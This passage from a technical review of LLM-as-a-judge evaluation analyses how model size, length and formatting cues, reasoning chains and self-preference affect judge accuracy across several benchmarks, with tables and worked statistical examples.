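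The gain on LLMBar is large, but most of it comes from the step to 4 billion parameters, where accuracy reaches 61.7%. Yang and colleagues compared neighbouring models with McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one judge gets right and the other gets wrong. After correcting for 18 such tests, they found a significant difference only between 1.7B and 4B, and only on LLMBar and Arena. Size may still matter above 4B. Accuracy on LLMBar rose another six points between 4B and 32B, but that gain is split over two steps, and tests on 419 pairs could easily miss it.

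The score of the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, suggests that it relied on a default. If it was right on 75 of LLMBar's 100 natural pairs, it was right on only about 37% of the adversarial ones. A larger judge with a firmer default would have done even worse on the adversarial pairs. The 4B judge did much better, so the extra parameters seem to have made it more discerning, at least at the small end of the size range.

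The reason PandaLM shows no gain is less clear. The judges still had room to improve, since MiniMax-M2.7 reached 85.7%, and the human annotators agreed with each other more closely than any judge agreed with them (a kappa of 0.920 compared with 0.753). The better answers in PandaLM may usually be longer and more polished, which would let a small judge do well by favoring those traits, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

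Order flips are harder to attribute to size. The MiniMax judges changed far fewer verdicts than Qwen3-1.7B when the order of the responses was swapped, and they were also less sensitive to padding. But the models come from different developers, so training could explain the difference as well as size could.

Zhou and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, all trained on examples meant to counter bias. Larger judges were more accurate with and without misleading cues, and they reversed fewer of their correct verdicts when the cues were added. Reward models with the same training reversed few verdicts at any size, which suggests that training mattered more than size for them.

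### Planting one known error

LLMBar's pairs often differ in several ways at once. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, wanted to know which kinds of error a judge misses, so they built a test set, JudgerEva, in which each wrong answer has one error of a known type. They took 2,092 questions on medicine, law, mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge, each with a known correct answer. GPT-4o then wrote a rival answer with one of four errors:

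- a fabricated fact that sounds plausible
- a reversed logical relationship, such as cause and effect
- an overclaim, which turns a qualified statement into an absolute one
- an omission of an essential condition, such as a case in which a drug is unsafe

Another GPT-4o call rated how hard each error was to spot, and the researchers regenerated the obvious ones up to three times. About a fifth still fell short of the target difficulty, but leaving them out changed no result by more than 2.4 percentage points.

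Each pair comes in three versions. The plain version has only the planted error, the polished version has a more formal and authoritative tone, and the padded version makes the wrong answer about twice as long. Seven judges compared every version in both orders.

Li and colleagues score robustness by strict accuracy, the share of pairs judged correctly in every version shown. An appendix sets this beside ordinary consistency, which also gives credit for being wrong every time. These are the results for order swaps across all three versions:

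| Judge | Same choice in both orders | Right in both | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.9% | 95.3% | 1.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.7% | 90.6% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 86.5% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 72.9% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.0% | 71.3% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | 61.0% | 19.9% |

Order-swap agreement ranks the judges almost exactly as strict accuracy does, which fits the earlier panels, but it does not reliably indicate the number of stable errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same agreement, but Gemini is wrong in both orders nearly twice as often. When GPT-4o-mini makes the same choice in both orders, that choice is wrong about a quarter of the time.

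The Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o families each have a larger and a smaller model, judging by how their developers position them. In all three families, the larger model changed fewer verdicts and made fewer stable errors, although the two Gemini models are very close. If the larger models differed only in having firmer defaults, they should have made more stable errors, especially on the padded pairs. The rewritten versions clearly had some effect, since GPT-4o was correct about 91% of the time on the plain pairs but only 79% of the time overall.

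The advantage of size did not extend to omissions. On the 523 plain pairs with this error, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 93% of the time and the larger Sonnet 4.5 86%, while GPT-4o-mini (95%) and GPT-4o (94%) were about level. Across the seven judges, those better at catching fabricated facts tended to be worse at noticing omissions (rank correlation −0.86), a weakness that a single accuracy figure would hide.

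### Hard pairs and circular selection

Most judges scored above 90% on most of these measures, so Li and colleagues made two harder subsets. Hard-Empirical has the 245 plain pairs that at least one of the seven judges got wrong. This selection is circular because the same judges are then evaluated on those pairs. If a researcher kept only the pairs that one judge got wrong, that judge would score zero on a rerun at temperature 0, however good it was.

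The researchers built the 139 Hard-Constructed pairs without regard to the judges' errors, by having Gemini 2.5 Pro add a minor flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the wrong one. GPT-4o-mini was right about 27% of the time on Hard-Empirical and 51% on Hard-Constructed, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 90% to 76%. The gap between them shrank from about 63 points to 25. Some of this is due to the mix of errors, since Hard-Empirical has far more fabricated facts, which GPT-4o-mini often misses, but that mix is itself a result of how the pairs were selected.

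Larger models also have a smaller advantage on Hard-Constructed. Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.3% to Haiku 4.5's 70.1%, GPT-4o scored 59.7% to GPT-4o-mini's 51.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.2% to Flash's 72.3%. The confidence intervals overlap within each family.

Five of the seven judges scored below 40% on the omission pairs in this subset, though there are only 30 of them. A plausible reason is that the correct answer now has a visible flaw, while the wrong answer's problem is something missing. The labels for these pairs are also less certain, since they depend on the omission being worse than the added flaw.

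### From JudgeBench to JudgeBench-Pro

JudgeBench-Pro is a harder version of JudgeBench in which the wrong answers are more appealing. To build it, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026, *BiasScope*) had a model rewrite the wrong answer in each of 620 pairs ten times, each time targeting a different bias, such as a preference for novel information. Of the 6,200 resulting pairs, they kept the 1,341 that Qwen3-32B got wrong in both answer orders. Annotators then removed 163 pairs in which both answers reached the same conclusion, leaving 1,178. The new wrong answers are only 8.4% longer than the old ones, so extra length probably isn't the main reason they mislead judges.

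Those 163 pairs are about 12% of those that reached the annotators. A model checker found matching answers in 8.5% of a sample of rewritten pairs that had not gone through the filter. Selecting for a judge's errors also tends to select for label errors, because a correct judgment is counted as an error when the label is wrong.

Li and colleagues ran their seven judges on JudgeBench and JudgeBench-Pro. The table averages three of their measures: accuracy on knowledge questions, accuracy on reasoning questions, and strict accuracy across both orders.

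| Judge | JudgeBench | JudgeBench-Pro | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 77% | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 68% | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 43% | 30.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 23% | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 19% | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 21% | 28.6 |

The two Claude models score similarly on JudgeBench, but Haiku 4.5's accuracy drops much more on adversarial pairs. A developer who chose Haiku because it was cheaper and nearly as accurate would be taking a larger risk than the JudgeBench scores suggest. The larger Gemini model also loses less accuracy than the smaller one.

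GPT-4o falls further than GPT-4o-mini on the adversarial pairs because it starts higher on ordinary ones, and the two end at almost the same level. The larger drop is therefore weak evidence that the smaller model is more robust. On knowledge questions, where both start at 60.7%, they fall by similar amounts (37.8 points for GPT-4o and 34.4 for GPT-4o-mini).

The added cues can't explain all of these falls, because the filter also selects for difficult questions. Qwen3-32B was more likely to fail in both orders on a question it couldn't solve, and other judges may also do badly on those questions. Lai and colleagues had annotators check that bias caused the errors, but it is hard to be sure why a model made a mistake. A cleaner comparison would test each judge on the same pairs before and after the rewrite.

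Lai and colleagues did run such a comparison on smaller models, using all of JudgeBench. Accuracy fell from 51.4% to 46.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 56.6% to 51.9% for the 7B model and from 62.3% to 52.2% for the 14B model. The 14B judge's lead over the 7B judge shrank from 5.7 points to 0.3. They had concluded that stronger models are less affected, because their search found 19 biases in the 14B model and 48 in the 1.5B model. The accuracy figures don't support that conclusion. However, each judge faced only cues that had already raised its own error rate on these pairs, so every judge was bound to get worse.

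### Accurate judges that are easy to mislead

Because judges differ in starting accuracy, Zhou and colleagues look only at pairs that a judge gets right before they add the cue. They then measure the share of those verdicts that become wrong, which can be called the reversal rate. They conclude that high accuracy does not guarantee resistance to bias.

The best example is a pair of reward models, both based on Llama 3.1 8B. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 was right on 83.1% of the original pairs and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on 83.0%, but their reversal rates were 23.3% and 11.4%, respectively. Since the two models have the same size and almost the same accuracy, the difference probably comes from their training.

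The reversal rate understates the difference because it doesn't count wrong verdicts that become right. Across 3,004 pairs, the first model lost 588 correct verdicts and gained 161, so its accuracy fell by about 14 points. The Skywork model lost 288 and gained 243, so most of its changes cancelled out and its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

Accuracy still helps predict resistance to the cues when judges differ widely in accuracy. Among the eleven language models that Zhou and colleagues used as judges, the published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.93 between accuracy and resistance. The seven reward models all had accuracies between 79% and 83%, and within that narrow range accuracy was a poor predictor of resistance.

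### How far built pairs generalise

Researchers build adversarial pairs to be difficult, so a judge's accuracy on them won't match its accuracy in everyday use. Accuracy on these pairs also depends on the source of the errors. When Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the wrong answers to 200 of their questions, all seven judges did worse, by an average of 17.8 points across the measures. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on fabricated facts dropped by 40 points. Yet GPT-4o had rated the new errors as no more subtle than the old ones.

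The judges' ranking was more stable than their scores. It hardly changed between the two sets of errors, except on omissions, where the correlation was only 0.25. The seven judges' rankings by strict accuracy across order swaps were also similar on six benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.87. Built pairs are therefore more useful for choosing between judges than for predicting how often a judge will be wrong.

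### Judges with a reversed default

A judge can also do well on adversarial pairs without assessing correctness. If the wrong answer is always the longer one, a judge biased toward shorter answers will pick the right one.

In the logistic model from earlier, this is a negative default. A judge with a discernment of 3 and no default is right on 95% of both cue-opposed and cue-aligned pairs. A judge with a discernment of 1 and a default of −2 is also right on 95% of cue-opposed pairs, but only 27% of cue-aligned ones. Both judges would get the same score on a test with only adversarial pairs.

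Some reward models have the reverse default and favor shorter answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of answers to school mathematics problems. Each pair contained a wrong answer and a correct one that was either about the same length or more than twice as long. An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older model did much better when the correct answer was long, consistent with a preference for length. Several newer models did worse when it was long, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer. Their developers had trained them on data meant to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this went too far. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) raises the same concern about existing corrections for length.

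These five included both of the Llama-based reward models that Zhou and colleagues compared, and all five showed a significant length effect in one direction or the other. The Skywork model's low reversal rate therefore doesn't establish that its scores are unaffected by length.

The judges that Zhou and colleagues trained to resist bias may have a similar problem. One based on Qwen2.5-7B was right on 72.1% of pairs before the researchers added cues and 77.4% afterwards. A reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B improved from 77.2% to 83.7%. A neutral judge shouldn't become more accurate when the wrong answer is made more attractive. In the extra training examples, the cue always favoured the worse answer, so the models could have learned to treat it as a sign of a bad answer. The filter may also have made the rewritten pairs easier than the originals, because it kept only pairs on which Gemini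 agreed with the label after the rewrite.

Cue-aligned pairs can help settle this question. For length, a simple way to make one is to truncate a complete answer, so that the longer version is better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tried this with five models that had different length preferences, including Claude, which leaned towards shorter answers, and Llama, which leaned towards longer ones. All five chose the complete answer at least 92% of the time, so Claude's preference for brevity rarely led it to pick the truncated answer.

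## Measuring preference for length and style

A judge that often picks the longer answer may be right to do so, because a longer answer can contain something useful that the shorter one omits. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an analysis that splits an answer's win rate into how desirable the answer is regardless of length and how much information it carries, which tends to grow with length. The analysis attributes most of the advantage of longer answers to the extra information. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found that human annotators also favoured the longer of two answers, 60.2% of the time after adjusting for ties.

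A length default is a preference for length beyond what the content justifies. If the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, a perfect judge picks the longer answer 60% of the time. A judge that picks it 50% of the time looks neutral but must be making mistakes.

### Correlating length with verdicts

Norman and colleagues subtracted the length of answer B from that of answer A and calculated the Pearson correlation between this difference and the judge's verdict. On 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench, the correlations for the 21 judges ranged from 0.0004 for Minimax M2.7 to 0.0103 for GPT-4o-mini. They conclude that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially, but warn that they used only one prompt and one definition.

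This definition doesn't account for quality. Suppose one answer in each pair is longer, always by the same amount, and the human labels favour it in 60% of pairs. The correlation between length and the labels is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and a judge that matches every label has the same correlation. A judge with a correlation of 0 is picking the longer answer too rarely, or perhaps guessing. Zero is the correct value only if the labels also have a correlation of zero, and Norman and colleagues don't report the labels' correlation.

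The values are also suspiciously small. Even if verdicts had nothing to do with length, a correlation based on 2,391 pairs would typically differ from zero by about 0.02 by chance, and all 21 values are closer to zero than that. Because all the judges saw the same pairs, this could be luck, but the order swap suggests another explanation.

Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer, and answer A is 200 words longer than answer B. The judge picks the first answer in the original order and the second after the swap. If the researchers recalculate the length difference after the swap, it changes from +200 to −200 and the correlation remains. If they keep the original +200, the two verdicts cancel out and the correlation is zero. The published definition doesn't specify which they did. Either way, these figures don't rule out a default preference for length.

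### Adding empty text

Padding makes an answer longer without making it better, so a change of verdict after padding is easier to interpret. Yang and colleagues added a fixed, innocuous string to answers from LLMBar and measured how often the judge's verdict changed. The rate was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges, which come from a different developer. Random variation explains little of the Qwen3-1.7B rate, since two runs of that model on the same pair nearly always agree.

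Yang and colleagues don't say whether they padded the better or the worse answer. A switch towards a padded worse answer is an error caused by length, while a switch away from a padded better answer means that the judge penalises filler.

A judge can also change fewer verdicts because it is more discerning, even if its default is just as strong. In the logistic model, suppose two judges have the same default, so that padding the worse answer takes 1 off the log-odds of a correct verdict for each. Accuracy falls from 73% to 50% for a judge with a discernment of 1, but only from 95% to 88% for a judge with a discernment of 3. The MiniMax judges were more accurate on LLMBar, which could explain at least part of their advantage.

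A test that pads answers can miss even a very firm default. If a judge always picks the longer answer, adding 20 words to an answer that is 100 words shorter than the other won't change its choice, and neither will padding the answer it already chose.

The choice of padding also matters, because a judge may learn to recognise a fixed string as filler but still favour wordy prose. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) instead used a model to add on-topic sentences that repeated what the answer already said. This is closer to the padding in real answers, though the model may add useful information despite its instructions.

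*Judging the Judges* separates a judge's preference for length from its ability to spot the better answer by having it compare an answer with an expanded version of itself, about 2.8 times as long. The correct verdict is a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. There were only 50 pairs, so Claude's score means it chose the shorter version just six more times than the longer one.

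### Subtracting the human preference

Mikhailov and colleagues compared how often judges and people prefer the longer answer. Their benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with separate human verdicts on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. They showed each pair to twelve judges in both orders, then subtracted the rate at which people preferred the longer answer from each judge's rate. On average, the judges preferred the longer answer 64.9% of the time, 4.7 percentage points more than people did.

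The excess was largest for naturalness (6.5 points), followed by truthfulness and safety (6.2 each), overall quality (3.2) and relevance (1.4). The safety result is odd, because the annotators called 94.6% of the safety comparisons ties. The judges gave all five verdicts in one response, so an overall preference for one answer may have influenced their safety verdicts.

The excess was 8.9 points in Norwegian and Spanish, 8.1 in Urdu, 7.5 in English and 3.1 in French. It was slightly negative in Yoruba (−0.7) and Hindi (−2.8). Annotators favoured the longer answer 77.0% of the time in Hindi, so a judge that guessed would have had an excess of −27 points there. Without the three judges that most often failed to give a usable verdict, the figures for Yoruba and Hindi were close to zero.

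The gap also grew with the difference in length. For overall quality, it was −0.2 points when the lengths differed by less than 25% and +9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Longer answers may have contained more information, but the annotators could take that into account too. When the annotators called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

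The table shows each judge's excess preference for length and how often it picked the same position after the two answers were swapped.

| Judge | Excess preference for the longer answer (points) | Same position in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +11.3 | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +9.9 | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +8.9 | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +6.8 | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.6 | 5.5% |
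| Llama 3.1 70B | +6.2 | 25.5% |
| GPT-5 | +3.7 | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.8 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.2 | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.8 | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | 49.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | −2.0 | 23.1% |

In both families with two sizes of the same generation, the larger judge picked the longer answer more often. Qwen2.5-72B was 10.8 points above Qwen2.5-7B, and Llama 3.1 70B was 4.4 points above Llama 3.1 8B. This may not mean that the larger judges are more biased towards length, because the smaller ones far more often picked the same position in both orders. A judge that does this picks the longer answer exactly once, which pulls its average towards 50%.

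A rough correction is to leave those comparisons out and assume the human figure was 60.2% for every judge. The small Llama model then favours the longer answer about 71% of the time and the large one 72%, so the difference almost disappears. For Qwen2.5, the figures are about 66% and 72%. Much of the apparent increase in length preference therefore comes from the larger judges being more consistent. Size doesn't explain the rest of the table either, since Qwen3-32B has a much smaller excess than the 70B and 72B models.

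Leaving ties aside, the excess depends on two kinds of error. If the longer answer is better in a share π of pairs, and the judge's error rates are E_o on cue-opposed pairs and E_a on cue-aligned pairs, then

excess = (1 − π)E_o − πE_a

An excess of zero therefore doesn't rule out errors. A judge that ignores the content and picks the longer answer at random 60% of the time has no excess when π is 0.6, but its accuracy is only 52%. The subtraction would also hide any length default the annotators have.

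Three judges appear in all three studies:

| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Net preference for the expanded answer (*Judging the Judges*) | Excess over humans, in points (Mikhailov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +6.6 |

The judges rank differently on each measure. Claude seems to dislike expansions that add little, but it favours naturally longer answers more than people do. Those answers may also be more detailed or polished in style, so comparing them doesn't isolate a preference for extra words. Gemini shows the opposite pattern, which is harder to explain.

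### Formatting and fluent reasoning

Researchers can measure a preference for style in the same ways. *Judging the Judges* paired plain prose with the same content in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold text. The net preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. The other judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, so better readability is unlikely to explain all of their preference.

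A fluent chain of reasoning can be an even stronger cue. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges assess single answers with and without the answering model's reasoning. The judges had to output "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without writing any reasoning of their own.

These are the results for 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Qwen3-32B wrote the answers, and 35.6% of them were correct.

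| Judge | Accepted, answer only | Accepted, with reasoning | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.8% | 93.6% | 54.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 69.4% | 94.2% | 56.2% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.2% | 93.4% | 42.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 56.8% | 74.6% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 61.2% | 52.6% | 64.0% | 67.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.8% | 8.8% | 73.0% | 70.4% |

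Seeing the reasoning led Qwen3-8B to accept 41 more of the 178 correct answers, but also 108 more of the 322 wrong ones. Its accuracy fell towards 35.6%, the score it would get by accepting every answer. It now rejected only 32 answers, but 30 of them were wrong, so it could still spot some errors.

This shift also makes the judge more stable. Two independent runs must agree at least 54% of the time if the judge accepts 63.8% of answers on average, and at least 88% of the time if it accepts 93.6%.

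On easy questions, accuracy can rise for the same reason. 95.8% of Qwen3-32B's answers to school mathematics problems were correct. When Qwen3-8B judged them, seeing the reasoning raised its acceptance rate from 81.8% to 99.8% and its accuracy from 81.6% to 95.6%, slightly below the 95.8% it would have scored by accepting every answer.

Larger Qwen3 judges were no more resistant, and all three ended up at about 41% accuracy. The stronger judges did better with Qwen3's reasoning, but not with DeepSeek-V3.1's. On factual questions that DeepSeek had answered, GPT-4o's acceptance rate rose from 52.8% to 91.6% when it saw the reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 51.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 55.8%.

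Tu and colleagues also tested whether fluency matters by adding four true but irrelevant statements to the start of each chain, such as the length of the Earth's orbit. On another set of factual questions, this cut Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate from 91.0% to 61.0% and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%. The added statements made the chains longer, so length alone can't explain why judges found the originals persuasive. When a judge compares two answers, showing the reasoning for only one would probably favour that answer, but Tu and colleagues didn't test this.

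### Telling a weaker default from a steadier judge

To test whether a larger judge has a weaker length default, researchers need its accuracy on both cue-aligned and cue-opposed pairs. In the logistic model, the default, w_d, is half the log-odds of a correct verdict on cue-aligned pairs minus half the log-odds on cue-opposed pairs. The discernment, w_q, is half the sum of the two log-odds.

This example adds two judges to the base judge and the more discerning judge from the earlier logistic example. The padding column shows how far accuracy falls when researchers pad the worse of two equally long answers. The excess column is calculated on the assumption that the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs.

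| Judge | w_q | w_d | Fall after padding (points) | Excess preference for length (points) | Accuracy on cue-aligned pairs | Accuracy on cue-opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0.5 | 10.9 | +4.2 | 82% | 62% |
| Steadier | 3 | 1.5 | 13.5 | +6.6 | 99% | 82% |
| More discerning | 3 | 0.5 | 2.8 | +1.3 | 97% | 92% |
| Weaker default | 1 | 0.15 | 3.0 | −2.5 | 76% | 70% |

The padding test gives almost the same result for the last two judges, although only one has a weaker default. The excess can't separate the two changes either, because it depends on both weights. The steadier judge is much more accurate than the base judge on cue-opposed pairs, but its default is as strong relative to its discernment as the base judge's. A lower temperature alone can produce this pattern, so both judges need to run at the same temperature, on pairs that are equally difficult and similar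 in other cues, such as formatting.

The length tests by Fein and colleagues included two sizes of one reward model. The 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork-Qwen model chose the correct answer 79.3% of the time when the answers were similar in length and 67.5% when the correct answer was longer. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the figures were 84.9% and 71.0%.

The larger model was more accurate in both cases, but the extra length lowered its log-odds by 0.83, compared with 0.61 for the smaller one. Its default preference for short answers was therefore no weaker than the smaller model's.

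## Preference for a judge's own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality justifies. Measuring it requires an estimate of how often those answers should win, because they differ in quality from other models' answers, sometimes by a lot. Authorship is a cue like length or polish, but researchers can't add or remove it as easily as padding.

A raw win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer, has no such estimate. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own solution 86.4% of the time against Mistral-7B and 15.8% of the time against GPT-4o. The judge was the same in both cases, so the difference mostly reflects how good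 the rival was. (Judges could also declare a tie, which is a natural verdict when both solutions are right.)

### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

To take quality into account, Chen, Wei and colleagues used tasks with an answer key or an executable test: mathematics, factual multiple-choice questions and short programming problems. They concentrated on pairs in which exactly one of the two answers was correct. Let a be the number of these pairs on which the judge picks its own correct answer, b the number on which it picks its own wrong answer, and n the number on which its own answer is wrong, whatever the verdict. Their two main measures are then

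- legitimate share = a / (a + b)
- harmful rate = b / n

They calculate each measure separately for every rival and average the seven results.

On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B's legitimate share was about 97% (96.6% in the paper's text and 97.3% in its full results), and its harmful rate was 86.2%. Both can be high because they have different denominators. Suppose a judge's own answer is the correct one in 300 pairs, and the judge picks it in 290 of them. In another 10 pairs, only the rival's answer is correct, but the judge still picks its own in 9. Its harmful rate is 9/10, or 90%, but its legitimate share is 290/299, or 97%, because its own answer is rarely the wrong one.

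Among the Qwen2.5 judges, the larger ones were mostly more accurate but also more likely to back their own mistakes:

| Judge | Accuracy as a judge, mathematics | Legitimate share, mathematics | Harmful rate, mathematics | Harmful rate, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.1% | 84.0% | 57.5% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.7% | 93.5% | 56.9% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.8% | 95.2% | 59.5% | 68.4% |
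| Qwen2.5-32B | 90.6% | 97.7% | 71.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.4% | 97.3% | 86.2% | 73.5% |

The 86.2% figure is less reliable than it looks. It averages 100% against five of the rivals, 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. The five perfect scores probably come from very few pairs, since a weak rival rarely solves a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong. An average weighted by the number of pairs would be lower.

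The full results also contain a contradiction. Against Phi-3.5, Qwen2.5-72B scores 100% on both measures, but a judge that always picks its own wrong answer can't have a perfect legitimate share. The two measures seem to use different verdicts, perhaps because only one allows ties. The factual questions are better evidence for the trend with size, because the larger models make more errors on them.

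### Subtracting a consensus verdict

Open-ended tasks have no answer key. For these, Chen, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 judge the same pairs, and treated the majority verdict as the "gold judgment". Their measure is

gold-judgment score = w_judge − w_gold

where w_judge is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer, and w_gold is the share in which the consensus picks that answer. A positive score indicates self-preference.

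The subtraction can change the conclusion. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct picked its own answer over Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's in 52.3% of pairs, while Llama picked Qwen's answer in 50.0%. The consensus picked Qwen's answer in 54.5% of pairs, so Qwen's bias, if anything, was slightly against its own answers. The two judges' rates alone would suggest slight self-preference by one or both of them.

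Chen, Wang and colleagues then had Qwen2.5 judges of different sizes compare their own answers with those of the same Llama model. The score was 41.7 percentage points for the 0.5B judge and 2.1 points for the 14B judge, and they concluded that larger judges favor their own answers less.

The usual risk with this method is that the models behind the consensus share mistakes. On 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, human annotators agreed with the consensus 74% of the time. The consensus gave the larger Llama model 66% of the wins, and the annotators gave it 63%. The 14B judge's score of 2 points is smaller than that three-point gap, so it is hard to distinguish from zero.

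### Why the two measures disagree about size

One measure finds that self-preference grows with size, and the other finds that it shrinks. Older results for GPT-4 show how both can be true. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared GPT-4's verdicts with human votes on pairs that included one of its own answers:

| | GPT-4 picked its own answer | GPT-4 picked the rival's answer |
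|---|---|---|
| People preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 |
| People preferred the rival's answer | 160 | 118 |

GPT-4 picked its own answer in 2,012 of the 2,238 pairs (89.9%), and people picked it in 1,960 (87.6%). The gold-judgment score subtracts the second rate from the first, which gives a self-preference of only 2.3 points. But when people preferred the rival's answer, GPT-4 still picked its own in 160 of 278 pairs, a harmful rate of 57.6%. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the pairs where they favoured its answer and 42.5% of the pairs where they didn't. Wataoka and colleagues measure self-preference as the difference between these two rates, which is 52 points for the same verdicts.

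The general relationship has the same form as the excess preference for length. If a judge's own answer is better in a share π of pairs, H is its harmful rate, and R is how often it rejects its own answer when that answer is better, then

subtraction score = (1 − π)H − πR

A larger judge usually writes better answers, so π is higher and its harmful rate, H, counts for less in the subtraction score. Suppose a small judge's answers deserve to win 10% of the time and it chooses at random on every pair. H and R are then both 50%, and its score is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5, or +40 points. A large judge whose answers deserve to win 90% of the time, with H at 80% and R at 5%, scores only +3.5 points. The large judge's harmful rate is 30 points higher than the small judge's, but its score is more than 36 points lower.

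The two studies also used different tasks and rivals, so this arithmetic may not explain the whole disagreement. The example also shows a weakness in both measures, since the small judge gets a very high subtraction score and a harmful rate of 50% even though its choices don't depend on authorship.

### A control for authorship

Harmful self-preference is measured only on questions that the judge itself got wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) objects that most earlier measurements therefore rely on the questions where a judge is most likely to back any wrong answer similar to its own, whoever wrote it. The judge may be unable to recognise the right answer, or may believe something false about the subject.

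Their control works as follows. They take a question on which the judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was right, and find another model that also got it wrong. The judge then compares that model's wrong answer with the same right answer. If s is the probability that the judge gives to the wrong answer, averaged over both orders, then

excess = s(own wrong answer) − s(another model's wrong answer)

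When several other models got the question wrong, the researchers average over those models. On open-ended tasks, "wrong" means the rival's answer is the better one according to the reference label. An excess of zero means the judge treats its own mistakes the same way as other models' mistakes.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier studies, including the two described above and Mahbub and Feng's, with 37,448 pairs in total. The excess was still statistically significant in 51% of the earlier results. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving 10.4% that might be due to authorship. (The abstract could be read as saying that the surviving results make up the 89.6%, but the body of the paper rules this out.)

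The reductions vary widely around the average. Some exceed 100%, which means the judge is more likely to back another model's mistake than its own. On MATH500, for example, Llama-3.1-8B backed its own wrong answers 4.7 points less often than other models' wrong answers. Such cases offset judges with a clear excess of support for their own mistakes in the average. For Llama-3.3-70B on factual questions, that excess was 23.3 points out of an original 65.4, or more than a third.

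The control also reverses the trend with size on AlpacaEval. These are the results for Qwen2.5 judges comparing their own answers with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's:

| Judge | Gold-judgment score (points) | Chance of picking its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +41.7 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +2.1 | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +2.6 | 22.3% | +11.9 |

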